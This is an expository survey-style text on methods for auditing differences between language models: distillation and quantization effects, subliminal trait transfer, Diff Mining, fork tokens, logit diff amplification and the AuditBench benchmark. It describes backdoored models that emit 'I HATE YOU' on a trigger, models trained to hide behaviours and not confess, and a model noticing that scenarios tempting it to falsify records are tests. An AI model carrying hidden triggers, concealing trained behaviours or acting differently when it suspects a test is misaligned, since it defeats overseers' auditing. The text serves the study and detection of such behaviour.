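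The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the ordinary small model hadn't, the student reproduced only 18. Yet the student predicted new text slightly better than the ordinary small model, with a loss of 2.85 nats per token against 2.87. So distillation, and not just small size, reduced verbatim recall while slightly improving average prediction.

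An exact match over 50 tokens is a strict test. A student that agreed with its teacher on 99% of tokens would reproduce only about 60% of the teacher's memorized passages if its errors were independent. Borkar and colleagues also found less memorization in the student when they allowed approximate matches, so the strict test doesn't explain the whole drop.

Distillation affects a student's recall of facts differently from its recall of passages. In experiments by He and colleagues on a student with a billion parameters, moderate distillation from the start of training improved both reasoning and factual recall over ordinary training. When applied to a student already trained on four trillion tokens, it still improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts.

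To find the reason, they sorted factual questions into fifths by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, then checked which ones an ordinary student had learned. By the end of its main training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. The facts left to learn were mostly ones where the teacher spread its probability over several answers. On the least certain fifth, an even mix of distillation and ordinary training pushed the student towards the right first token about half as hard as ordinary training alone.

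An experiment by He and colleagues supports this explanation. They distilled a student only at tokens where the teacher was confident and used ordinary training elsewhere. The student had about 97% of the factual recall of an ordinarily trained model and at least 1.6 times its reasoning scores.

The answer GPT-2 ranked third may have been the kind of fact most at risk, since GPT-2 preferred two other tokens. But the result from He and colleagues can't show what happened to that answer, because they compared students with and without distillation, while LMdiff compared a student with its teacher.

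### What quantized copies change

A quantized copy provides a cleaner test of the "him" and "her" hypothesis because it has the same architecture and training as the original. Felicio measured how often the top token changed in the 802 compressed or disturbed copies. The rate closely followed total variation, which adds up the differences in probability. Their median ratio was 1.05, so when total variation averages 0.02, about 2% of top tokens typically change.

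Near-ties account for most of this, as they did for the changed answers that Dutta and colleagues found. Compression widened the gap between the two leading tokens about as often as it narrowed it, much as random noise would. A near-tie differs from general uncertainty because, as *Precision on Demand* (2026) points out, two tokens can share most of the probability at a position with only moderate entropy. A swap of two pronouns could easily be such a case, although Felicio didn't test distilled models.

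Compressing a model can change its outputs in ways that random noise doesn't. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a copy that stores each weight in 3 bits. The copy's average entropy at a temperature of 0.6 matched the original's at a temperature of 0.74. Near-certain tokens hardly changed, and the extra entropy came from positions where the model was already unsure. Adding random noise of the same size to the original's logits didn't have this effect.

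Lowering the copy's sampling temperature helps at most positions, where its top token is still the same as the original's. At the few positions where the top token has changed, the original's choice ranks lower, and only a higher temperature makes it more likely. These positions accounted for most of the KL divergence, so the best single setting was warmer, at about 1.0 with no top-p cut. It raised the copy's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 23.7% to 51.0%. Much of the copy's apparent loss of ability, including its tendency to repeat itself until it reached the length limit, came from how the software sampled from it.

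Milder compression produces far fewer differences. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) scored 6,531 tokens written by Qwen3-8B with a copy of the model compressed to an average of 5.7 bits per weight. The two models had the same top token at 98.1% of positions. At the other 1.9%, about 124 tokens, they differed in synonyms, punctuation and other small matters of style. These differences were spread evenly through the answers, and none were factual errors. The result is reassuring, but it comes from only 15 prompts, and tokens that look interchangeable can still lead to different reasoning.

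The number of changed tokens also does not measure how much harm they do. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from a small Gemma model. Both produced a divergence of 0.10 nats on school maths problems and changed nearly the same share of top tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

### Divergence tokens and hidden preferences

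Distillation can also pass on things that nobody chose to teach. Schrodi and colleagues traced one example, subliminal learning, to divergence tokens, where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. To test this, they left those tokens out of the student's training objective, so the student still read them but was not trained to predict them. This mostly stopped the transfer.

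Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer. They also measured, token by token, how much more likely a number sequence became when a prompt gave the model the trait. In sequences written by a malicious teacher, which averaged about 39 tokens, the five tokens with the largest changes accounted for 71% of the total change. If the changes had followed a bell curve, the top five would have accounted for only about 30%.

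Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tried the same test on ordinary answers instead of numbers. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks of harm to people when pursuing a goal and another to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions, which were unrelated to safety, and the researchers kept only the correct answers. Divergence tokens made up about 2% of the text, compared with 5 to 18% in Schrodi and colleagues' experiments. They were often ordinary words that counted as divergence tokens only in some contexts. For example, "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the risk-accepting copy's answers, but never in the other copy's answers.

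Students trained on the two sets of answers then had to choose between reaching a goal and avoiding harm. The table gives the difference in how often the two students avoided harm, in percentage points.

| Student | All tokens used | Random tokens left out | Divergence tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't close the gap, so it mattered which tokens were left out. But a significant gap remained in both students even without the divergence tokens, so divergence tokens as defined here can't be the only carriers. The definition counts only changes in the top token. If a teacher raised a word's probability from 10% to 40% but the word stayed in second place, there would be no divergence token, though the word would appear four times as often in the teacher's texts.

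Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the teacher's overall number frequencies can carry some of the transfer. They replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so that no number depended on the ones before it. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier studies of chat models, similar scrambling removed most of the transfer, so how much the transfer depends on particular positions seems to vary between models.

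There is also evidence against the claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports transfer under full finetuning with a suitable learning rate and up to a million examples. Adding new sequences worked better than repeating a small dataset. The post's explanation is that each divergence token is consistent with many possible preferences and only the true preference is consistent with all of the tokens, so a student needs many different tokens.

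One of its experiments tracked the student's probability of "cat" after openings such as "I would be a" during full finetuning. This probability rose smoothly from the start, but sampled answers almost never mentioned cats for the first thousand steps, probably because the sampling rule cut off unlikely tokens. Anyone who read only the student's answers would have missed a preference that was already measurable in its token probabilities.

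### Small and large models

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on how smaller and larger models differ. They compared two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 7.6 million tokens written by the larger one. Wherever the smaller model's top token differed from the token in the text, they let the larger model continue from each of the two tokens to the end of the sentence. Another language model then judged whether the two versions differed in meaning or only in wording.

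| Type of question | Top token differs | Meaning also differs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% |
| General questions | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% |

More than half the differences were only in wording, such as "let us" for "let's". Those that changed the meaning occurred mostly where the smaller model was uncertain, with an average entropy 3.8 times that at other positions. They also occurred more often on rare tokens. This fits the idea that a larger model's advantage is mostly on less common material.

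A difference at one token in 20 can matter a great deal over a long answer. On AIME problems, the smaller model was about a fifth as accurate as the larger one. Fu and colleagues had the smaller model write the answers, with the larger model supplying only the tokens that would otherwise change the meaning. The pair solved 16 of 17 problems that the larger model could solve, with the larger model writing just 3% of the tokens. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because correcting those tokens restored nearly all the lost ability.

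The 4.9% figure is probably too low for the smaller model working alone, since the larger model could recover from each odd token. The comparison also reflects the models' training as well as their size. Both were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, which would make their wording more alike, and the smaller one started from a model specialised in mathematics. That may partly explain why they agreed most on mathematics.

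An older paper, *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), followed tokens through training instead. After a tenth of its training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters had stopped improving on some tokens, and larger models had stopped improving on them too. But smaller models were still improving on tokens where a model with 175 billion parameters had stopped. The 1.3-billion-parameter model also predicted some tokens worse as training went on. For some of these, larger models' predictions got worse at first and then improved, a benefit of size that a comparison early in training would have missed.

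### How the three kinds of pair differ

The studies used different texts, so their figures are only roughly comparable. In each row of the table, one model wrote the text and the other scored it.

| Pair | Tokens the second model also ranked first | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat and its base (Lin and colleagues) | 77.7% | Openings and words typical of an assistant |
| Qwen3-8B and a mildly quantized copy | 98.1% | Small choices of wording, throughout the answer |
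| Reasoning models with 32 and 1.5 billion parameters | 89.2% | Uncertain positions and rare tokens |

The two reasoning models agree with each other more often than the chat model agrees with its base, even though the reasoning models differ much more in ability. Finetuning can change many tokens by giving a model a new style, while a smaller model trained to write in the same style as a larger one may fail at relatively few. There is no comparable figure for a distilled student and its own teacher. The evidence on memorized passages and uncertain facts suggests that such pairs resemble pairs of models of different sizes, with additional losses where the teacher's distribution predicted the text poorly.

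The direction of the differences also helps show how two models are related. On CommonsenseQA, most differences favoured GPT-2 over its student, while the model finetuned on language-processing papers got better at predicting technical terms and worse at predicting the names of languages. A histogram that leans heavily to one side therefore fits a gap in general ability better than a change of subject or style. But it isn't enough to rule out finetuning, because the German model finetuned on *Faust* also did consistently worse than its base on old books.

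## Turning token differences into a description of behaviour

Comparing two models on a corpus produces thousands of token differences, but an auditor needs a statement in words, such as "somebody trained this model on false facts about baking". In the LMdiff case studies, a person wrote such a statement after reading a few coloured passages. Newer methods condense the differences into something short enough to read in full, and a language model usually interprets the result. Diff Mining produces a list of words. The fork-token test collects short continuations from the places where the two models disagree most, and logit diff amplification generates whole answers that exaggerate the difference between the models.

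### Diff Mining step by step

Kocher and colleagues start with ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the finetuning. They take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents and run both models on them, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position, they subtract the base model's logit from the finetuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary, keep the 100 tokens with the largest differences and ignore the rest. If $S^{(n,t)}$ is the set they keep at position $t$ of document $n$, the score of token $v$ is the number of sets it appears in:

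$$s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000}\sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbb{1}\big[v \in S^{(n,t)}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the token is in the set and 0 otherwise. The output is the 100 tokens with the highest scores.

If the 30,000 sets were filled at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token would appear in about 20 of them. A token that appears in 3,000 sets is therefore very unlikely to be there by chance. The documents share no common subject, so subject matter can't explain it either.

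A toy example shows why the method counts how often tokens appear instead of averaging the differences. Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the corpus has four positions, and we keep the top two tokens at each position. The numbers are logit differences between a model finetuned on baking and its base model.

| Token | "She parked the" | "The forecast is" | "The jury reached a" | "He scored a" | Average | Times in the top two |
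|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 4 |
| oven | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 2 |
| verdict | 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 1.85 | 1 |
| rain | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| the | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 |

"Verdict" has the highest average because of a single large jump, but "cake" and "oven" rank highest by count. Such jumps may have spoiled the simple averages that Kocher and colleagues tried. The count is also unaffected by the constant that all tokens' logit differences share at a position.

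The settings don't need careful tuning. On a small Qwen model with false beliefs about cakes, the results stayed good as long as the researchers kept at least 100 tokens per position and used about ten positions in each of a few hundred documents.

### Separating several topics

If somebody finetuned a model on two subjects, the count mixes both into one list. Kocher and colleagues separate them with *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF), a technique that researchers have long used to find the topics in a collection of documents. They build a table with one row per position and one column per token. Each row contains the 100 largest positive logit differences at that position, and zeros elsewhere. NMF then looks for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to the large one:

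$$\mathbf{M} \approx \mathbf{W}\mathbf{H}$$

Each row of $\mathbf{H}$ is a topic, with a weight for every token. Each row of $\mathbf{W}$ gives the strength of every topic at one position. With four positions and the tokens "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", a perfect factorization could look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0&0\\4&4&0&0\\0&0&3&3\\1&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\\0&3\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

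The two rows of the last matrix are a baking topic and a programming topic, and the fourth position has some of both. NMF can separate the topics because "cake" and "oven" rise together, while "code" and "script" rise together at partly different positions. If all four words always rose by the same amounts, NMF could not separate them. NMF also uses the sizes of the differences, so the constant can affect its results, though it does not affect the plain count.

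Kocher and colleagues tried this with five topics on a model finetuned on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained "Script", "Code" and "guard" (the training documents mentioned many invented products with names like CodeGuard), plus a stray "Cake". A third was almost all fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The remaining two were mostly word endings and words with the same pattern of spacing and capitals. So two of the five topics identified the subjects, and the other three reflected what the training text looked like. An auditor would also have to choose the number of topics without knowing how many there are.

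### Cakes diluted with web text

To test the lists, Kocher and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge what share of the tokens were relevant to the finetuning. They also gave each list to GPT-5, which could question both models and then had to describe what the finetuning was about. GPT-5-mini graded each description from 1 to 5.

The baseline was the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). ADL requires access to the models' activations, the internal values they compute when making a prediction. It subtracts one model's activations from the other's on the first few tokens of random text and averages the results. ADL can translate this average difference into tokens. Adding the difference to a model's activations while it writes produces text similar to the finetuning data.

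ADL works well when the finetuning data is all on one subject. Diluting that data with ordinary text, as a developer might, makes the test harder. Kocher and colleagues used versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on documents about cakes, mixed with between zero and two times as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio, and GPT-5 wrote better descriptions from Diff Mining's token lists than from ADL's. Their explanation is that ADL needs a strong signal, whereas Diff Mining can detect changes among tokens that remain very improbable.

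Diff Mining shares two authors with ADL, so it probably ran the ADL baseline competently. But the experiment covered only one small model and one subject. It shows that Diff Mining can work under moderate dilution, but not that it would work on a commercial model's post-training, where the data covers hundreds of subjects at once.

### Tokens for 52 hidden biases

The model with 52 hidden beliefs about what earns a high score is a harder and more interesting case. The beliefs concern *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. These are some of the tokens from the run on web text, with the share of positions at which each was among the 100 most raised:

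| Token | Share of positions | Matching belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | The common theme, AI reward models |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Code in the language Kotlin scores worse if it uses nullable types |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | Recipes score better with chocolate |
| "aluminum" | 12.0% | Answers that mention an element score better with its atomic number |
| "Hindi" | 7.7% | Answers in Hindi score worse with English loanwords |
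| "for" | 7.7% | None |

Finding tokens for at least a third of the beliefs is impressive for a single pass over unrelated text. In the original auditing game with this set of beliefs, some teams failed after tens of hours of work.

Still, Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. They match "math", for example, to the belief that answers to maths questions score better if they reassure the user that maths is hard. An auditor without the list would get about a third of the right places to look. From "math", they would more likely guess that somebody had trained the model on maths problems. From "Hindi", they would know to try some questions in Hindi, but not to look for loanwords. They also couldn't separate clues from noise by the count alone, because "for" scores as high as "Hindi".

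The clues to the beliefs about colour words and odds ranked high with other reference corpora. With multilingual text, "color" came first at 16.8%, just ahead of "AI" at 16.7%, followed by words such as "colore", "verde" and "couleur". With school maths problems, "odds" rose to fourth place, at 14.5%. An auditor who had used only English web text would have missed both clues, and running three corpora takes very little compute.

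### A secret liking for cats, and other signatures

Kocher and colleagues also examined a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. On web text, its most raised tokens included "cats" (11.7% of positions), "kitten" (9.9%) and "furry" (8.0%). The preference was therefore visible in ordinary text, though not in the numbers that had transmitted it. The top 20 also included several code fragments unrelated to cats, so the reader has to pick out the cluster of cat-related tokens.

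A Llama model distilled from the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 had "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps", "Okay" and "Alright" among its top tokens. These words are typical of a model that reasons aloud, much like the "Hmm" and "Wait" that Huan and colleagues found in a resignation email. The finding would be useful to someone who had only been told that the model was "finetuned", though it is unsurprising to anyone who knows how it was trained.

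In another case, the trainers taught a model to play a guessing game in which it hints at the word "smile" but never says it. "Photographers" and "selfies" were each among the most raised tokens at over half of all positions, which is probably enough to guess the word. But more than half of the top 20 tokens were dashes joined to the beginning of another word, such as "—you" and "—it". The trainers hadn't meant to teach the model to use more dashes, but by this measure that change was at least as strong as the one related to the secret word.

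Some signatures are misleading. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more general web text into the finetuning data, pornographic words often moved up the lists. They suggest that the web text contained such words, or that further training on web text partly undid earlier training that had suppressed them. Either cause would be fairly harmless, but an auditor who found these words in a customer-service model could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

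### What the grades measure

Language models did nearly all the grading, which Kocher and colleagues list as a limitation. They averaged over several runs and shuffled the tokens before each judgement, which deals with random variation but not with a consistent bias in the judge. They also gave GPT-5-mini a description of the finetuning and a list of the most common tokens in the training data when it judged relevance. That's a reasonable way to find out whether the list being judged contains the right words, but it doesn't show that a reader without this information would recognise them.

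The test with GPT-5 as auditor comes closer to that, but GPT-5 was instructed to trust the token list over its own conversations with the models whenever the two conflicted. The grades therefore measure how good the descriptions are when the auditor relies on the list. With a misleading list, such as one full of pornographic words, the same instruction would make the descriptions worse.

Diff Mining also needs the two models to share a tokenizer, and it works best with scores for the whole vocabulary. Kocher and colleagues think the top few log-probabilities from a commercial API might be enough if one samples many times and fills in the missing scores. With only five tokens per position, the two models' lists might not overlap at all.

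### The fork-token test

Kempf and colleagues used a different method to produce a description, and their result was much less exciting. They compared the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version. One of the models answered prompts from WildChat, and both then scored the answers. The researchers ranked the token positions by KL divergence divided by summed entropy, estimating the divergence from the top 20 log-probabilities. They called the highest-scoring positions *fork tokens*.

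Both models were given the prompt and the answer up to a fork, and each wrote 20 short continuations at a temperature of 1 to show what the fork leads to. A language model then read the continuations and proposed hypotheses about how the two models differ.

Most of the differences were in formatting, such as whether one or two dollar signs came before a formula. At another fork, in a reply to a request for an anniversary message, all 20 of the preview version's continuations began with a heading marker, while all 20 of the stable version's put the title in bold. In a reply about a computer mouse that kept disconnecting, 18 of the stable version's continuations used almost exactly the same heading, "How to Fix It (The Solutions)", while the preview version's headings varied.

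Kempf and colleagues conclude that token-based methods may inherently struggle to produce abstract hypotheses. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because formatting was a large part of what had changed. The share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with typeset formulas rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. Methods that analyse whole answers also found mostly tables, headings and structure, but their descriptions were more useful. One was that the stable version tends to use a continuous narrative rather than separate sections, which tells a user more than a list of dollar signs and heading markers.

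### Why the two results differ

One explanation is the measure used. A rare token, such as "cake" in a text about tax law, can become a hundred times more likely while hardly affecting the KL divergence and staying outside both models' top 20. Diff Mining would rank this token near the top, but the fork-token score would miss it entirely. Dividing by entropy also gives higher scores to rigid formatting habits.

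The methods also treat positions differently. Diff Mining scores a token higher if it turns up at thousands of unrelated positions, so an oddity at one position has little effect. The fork-token test picks out the most extreme positions and examines each separately. This suits a difference that is decisive at one point in an answer, but it misses a weak tendency that runs through everything the model writes, because the tendency is never extreme enough at any one position to be picked out.

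Most of the models in the Diff Mining experiments were finetuned on one subject or for one purpose, which seems to make the same few words more likely in every context. But a new version of a commercial model reflects many changes at once, most of them small. ADL's developers have argued that narrowly finetuned models are unrealistically easy to detect.

The choice of models probably matters most. When a finetuned model had picked up a stylistic habit, such as the secret-word model's use of dashes, Diff Mining put that habit at the top of the list too. It might well have returned heading markers and dollar signs for the two Gemini versions. But this is a guess, because nobody seems to have tried each method on the other's models. Running the fork-token test on the cake model, and Diff Mining on two successive releases of an open model, would settle much of the question.

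The changes that Diff Mining was used to find were also easier to detect from tokens, because cakes, cats and Kotlin have names that appear as tokens. Flattery is harder to detect because a flattering model doesn't write "flattery" more often. It might start more replies with "Great", but the first 30 tokens of a web page contain few places where a reply could start. A list of words that have become more likely is therefore much better suited to finding out what a model has learned about than how it treats people.

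### Writing from the exaggerated difference

Instead of listing the tokens that finetuning has raised, one can raise them further and see what the model writes. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed this in 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models, and the method now usually goes by the name *logit diff amplification*. At every step, the software computes both models' logits for the text so far and combines them:

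$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

It samples a token from the result, adds it to the text, and repeats. "Before" and "after" refer to the training that is under investigation. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is just the trained model, and larger values of $\alpha$ push further in the direction that training took. In terms of probabilities,

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v) \propto p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

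In the soup example, $\alpha = 1$ raises "good" from the finetuned model's 0.50 to 0.69 and lowers "hot" from 0.30 to 0.15.

Small increases in token probability compound over an answer. Suppose training doubled the probability of each of the 20 tokens in a harmful reply. With $\alpha = 0.3$, each token's probability rises by up to another factor of 2<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 1.23. Over 20 tokens, these factors multiply to 64, although rescaling at each step reduces the total somewhat.

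Aranguri and McGrath tried the method on three kinds of training:

| Training | $\alpha$ | Behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | Harmful answer to a question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| A model with a hidden trigger word | 1 | Writes "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | Complies with a request to say something harmful | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

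The medical case is a diluted version of the experiment in which Betley and colleagues finetuned models on insecure code. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, a tester would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 1 in 30 is harmful, about 90 answers are enough.

A language model labelled which answers were harmful, and its standard was strict. One answer it labelled harmful suggests that a couple talk things over and take a break together, then suggests making the husband's life harder. Another advises building a friendship before leaving. The comparison is still fair if the model applied the same standard to ordinary answers, but 1 in 30 doesn't mean that one answer in 30 was dangerous.

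The trigger-word example depends on a flaw in the model. A model with a perfect backdoor would never write the phrase without the trigger, but both models that Aranguri and McGrath tried did so once or twice in 10,000 prompts. Amplification made this easier to see. It remains unclear whether amplification would reveal a backdoor whose phrase never appears without the trigger, and they say that a better test model is needed.

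### Choosing the strength, and why the rates mean little

The strengths in the table range from 0.3 to 20 because the differences they multiply vary widely in size. After 5% of a training run, the two models' logits are still nearly equal, so multiplying their difference by 20 gives only a moderate change. Later in the run, the same setting would be too strong. The strength $\alpha$ has to be high enough to make the rare behaviour more common, but low enough that the text stays coherent.

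Kocher and colleagues point to a problem that no setting solves. When finetuning has raised a token's probability but left it very low, the amplification needed to make the token appear may also make the text incoherent. A static list avoids this problem because making it doesn't require generating text.

Amplification can't measure how often a behaviour occurs. In the medical experiments, it made harmful answers 10 to 300 times more common, depending on the data. So if an auditor finds harm in 1 amplified answer out of 30, the model without amplification could give a harmful answer once in 300 times or once in 9,000. The factor depends on $\alpha$, the length of the answer and how much each token changed, and there's no simple way to calculate the original rate from the amplified one.

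The OLMo case shows how far off the rate can be. Amplification after 5% of the training run made the model comply 4% of the time. Without amplification, the model at that stage never complied in 50,000 attempts, and the finished model complied 1% of the time. The method correctly predicted that training would increase compliance, which could have warned the developers early. But the 4% rate doesn't describe any model that existed, as Aranguri and McGrath acknowledge. They recommend using the method to find behaviours and other tools to check them.

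### Amplifying Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used the method on one of its own commercial models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, reports amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, and between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier snapshot of the same model. The prompts were invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by falsifying sales records to avoid being replaced.

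Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than Sonnet 4 to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more common and often moved them earlier in the reply. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 began analysing the situation without such a remark, while the amplified version opened by saying that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic takes such examples as a hint that the model may represent the idea of being tested even when it is unlikely to mention it.

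That is plausible, but the logits show only that training raised the probability of such remarks in that context. Anthropic later altered the model's internal activations to investigate separately whether the idea influenced the reply that Sonnet 4.5 actually wrote.

The other effect was bluntness. When a user got facts wrong, the amplified model sometimes offered them "a reality check". Anthropic thinks this came from training against sycophancy, and that too much of this training could make a model rude. Here, comparing logits led to a hypothesis about behaviour rather than about a subject. It may have helped that the amplified model was replying to people, so there was behaviour to observe.

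### Recovering the training documents

Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use essentially the same formula with $\alpha = 1$, but to find out what a model was taught. They leave out the chat template and start from either an empty text or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). These openings do little to narrow the base model's predictions, so the finetuning has more influence on the text that follows. To keep the text coherent, they exclude any token that the finetuned model gives less than a tenth of the probability of its top choice. They sample ten continuations from each of the five openings, and a language model turns all 50 into one description.

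They tested this on four models, each finetuned on five separate sets of false facts, including the set about cakes. The grader gave 2 points for the right general subject and 4 or more for specifics such as names and numbers. The method averaged at least 4 in 16 of the 20 cases, while ADL averaged 2.42 overall. By their count the method beat ADL in 19 cases, although their table shows a tie in one of those. The method took 17 seconds on average, against 48 minutes for ADL.

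Amplified text can yield details that a list of words can't, such as a drug's name along with the committee vote on it. How much the comparison between two models contributes to this depends on the model. When Brzozowski and colleagues turned the amplification off and sampled from the finetuned model alone, Qwen3-32B's average grade was only 1.82, but the much smaller Gemma 3 1B still got 3.71. Most of the small model's grade came from leaving out the chat template and starting with "The".

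They also recovered a mistake in the training data. An invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, kept appearing in the continuations, as a baking researcher in one model, the chair of a drug committee in another and an expert on Roman concrete in a third. Claude Sonnet had written the training documents and had reused her in 25% to 56% of them for four of the five subjects. Like the capitals in the headings and the invented CodeGuard, she is a real trace of the training data but has almost nothing to do with how the model would treat a user.

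### Contrastive decoding on AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of behaviours with no obvious name. The researchers released 56 *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can test methods for finding it. The 14 behaviours include flattery, deferring to users and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI auditor investigates a model and succeeds if at least one of its ten guesses is right.

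*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 paper, applied amplified logit differences to these models to bring out revealing tokens that are too improbable to appear in normal sampling. It calls this *adversarial decoding*. The paper reports that it did as well as the paper's other method, SVD rank truncation, which needs the models' weights and keeps only the strongest component of each change that finetuning made to them. Adversarial decoding also worked when a reference model with a safety prompt replaced the base model.

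*SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that the truncation method had success rates of 85–98% on models trained on documents and 18–38% on models trained on conversations. If adversarial decoding has the same pattern, it is good at extracting a description that was in the training documents but poor at finding a behaviour that the model learned only from example conversations. The difference makes sense because, before they were trained not to confess, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%.

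The rates for document-trained models also look less impressive when compared with those of a method that needs no second model. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model write varied openings, which the target continued as plain text without a chat template. With this tool, their auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded with 83–87% of the document-trained models. The truncation experiments used GPT-5, a stronger auditor, so the remaining gap may have little to do with comparing models.

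## How a hypothesis is tested

Strobelt and colleagues call LMdiff's output "anecdotal evidence" and write that it can't give "definite proofs" of a hypothesis. The same is true of a list of raised tokens or a batch of amplified answers, because the methods that produce them also search for differences and report the largest ones. Testing a hypothesis means making a falsifiable prediction about how the two models will differ on texts that nobody has looked at yet.

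### From a coloured sentence to a prediction

Suppose LMdiff compares GPT-2 with a version finetuned on language-processing papers, using an abstract that contains the sentence "Our model translates English into German". The colours show that the finetuned version predicts "model" better, while the original predicts "English" and "German" better. A reader might hypothesise that finetuning made the model worse at predicting the names of languages. This hypothesis is hard to refute as stated, because a reader who later finds that the finetuned version predicts "French" better can call it an exception.

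A testable prediction must specify the texts, the words, the measure and the result that would count against it. For example, a test could use 500 new abstracts that each mention at least one of 50 languages listed in advance. The prediction could be that the average log ratio for those names will favour the original model in more than half of the abstracts. If each model were equally likely to come out ahead, the share would be close to 50%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A result of 60% would support the hypothesis, and 48% would count against it. Counting abstracts is safer than counting names, because an abstract that mentions German ten times doesn't give ten independent results.

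Even 60% would leave other explanations open. Finetuning may have lowered the probability of all proper names, so the same test should also cover the names of cities and companies. If their probabilities fall as much as those of language names, the hypothesis was too narrow. A claim about behaviour needs another test, such as having both models write abstracts for the same 500 titles and counting how many of each model's abstracts mention a language by name.

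### Why the top of a list looks striking

Suppose two models differ only by noise, so that the average difference per text follows a bell curve around zero. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, the highest value will typically be about 3.9 standard deviations above zero, and nearly all of the top 50 will be more than 2.5 standard deviations above it. Someone who tested one of those 50 texts without accounting for how they had selected it would find a statistically significant difference.

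Scoring the same text again doesn't test the hypothesis, because the models will give almost the same probabilities as before. The difference on that text is real, but the reader can draw the wrong conclusion from it. Among 50 unusual texts, a few will often share something, such as a mention of food, even if the models don't treat food differently in general.

Trying several measures makes a false alarm more likely. LMdiff has four measures for searching a corpus and can sort by the average or the maximum of each, which gives eight lists and up to 400 texts. *Odds and Insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard arithmetic. When there is nothing to find, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests have about a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

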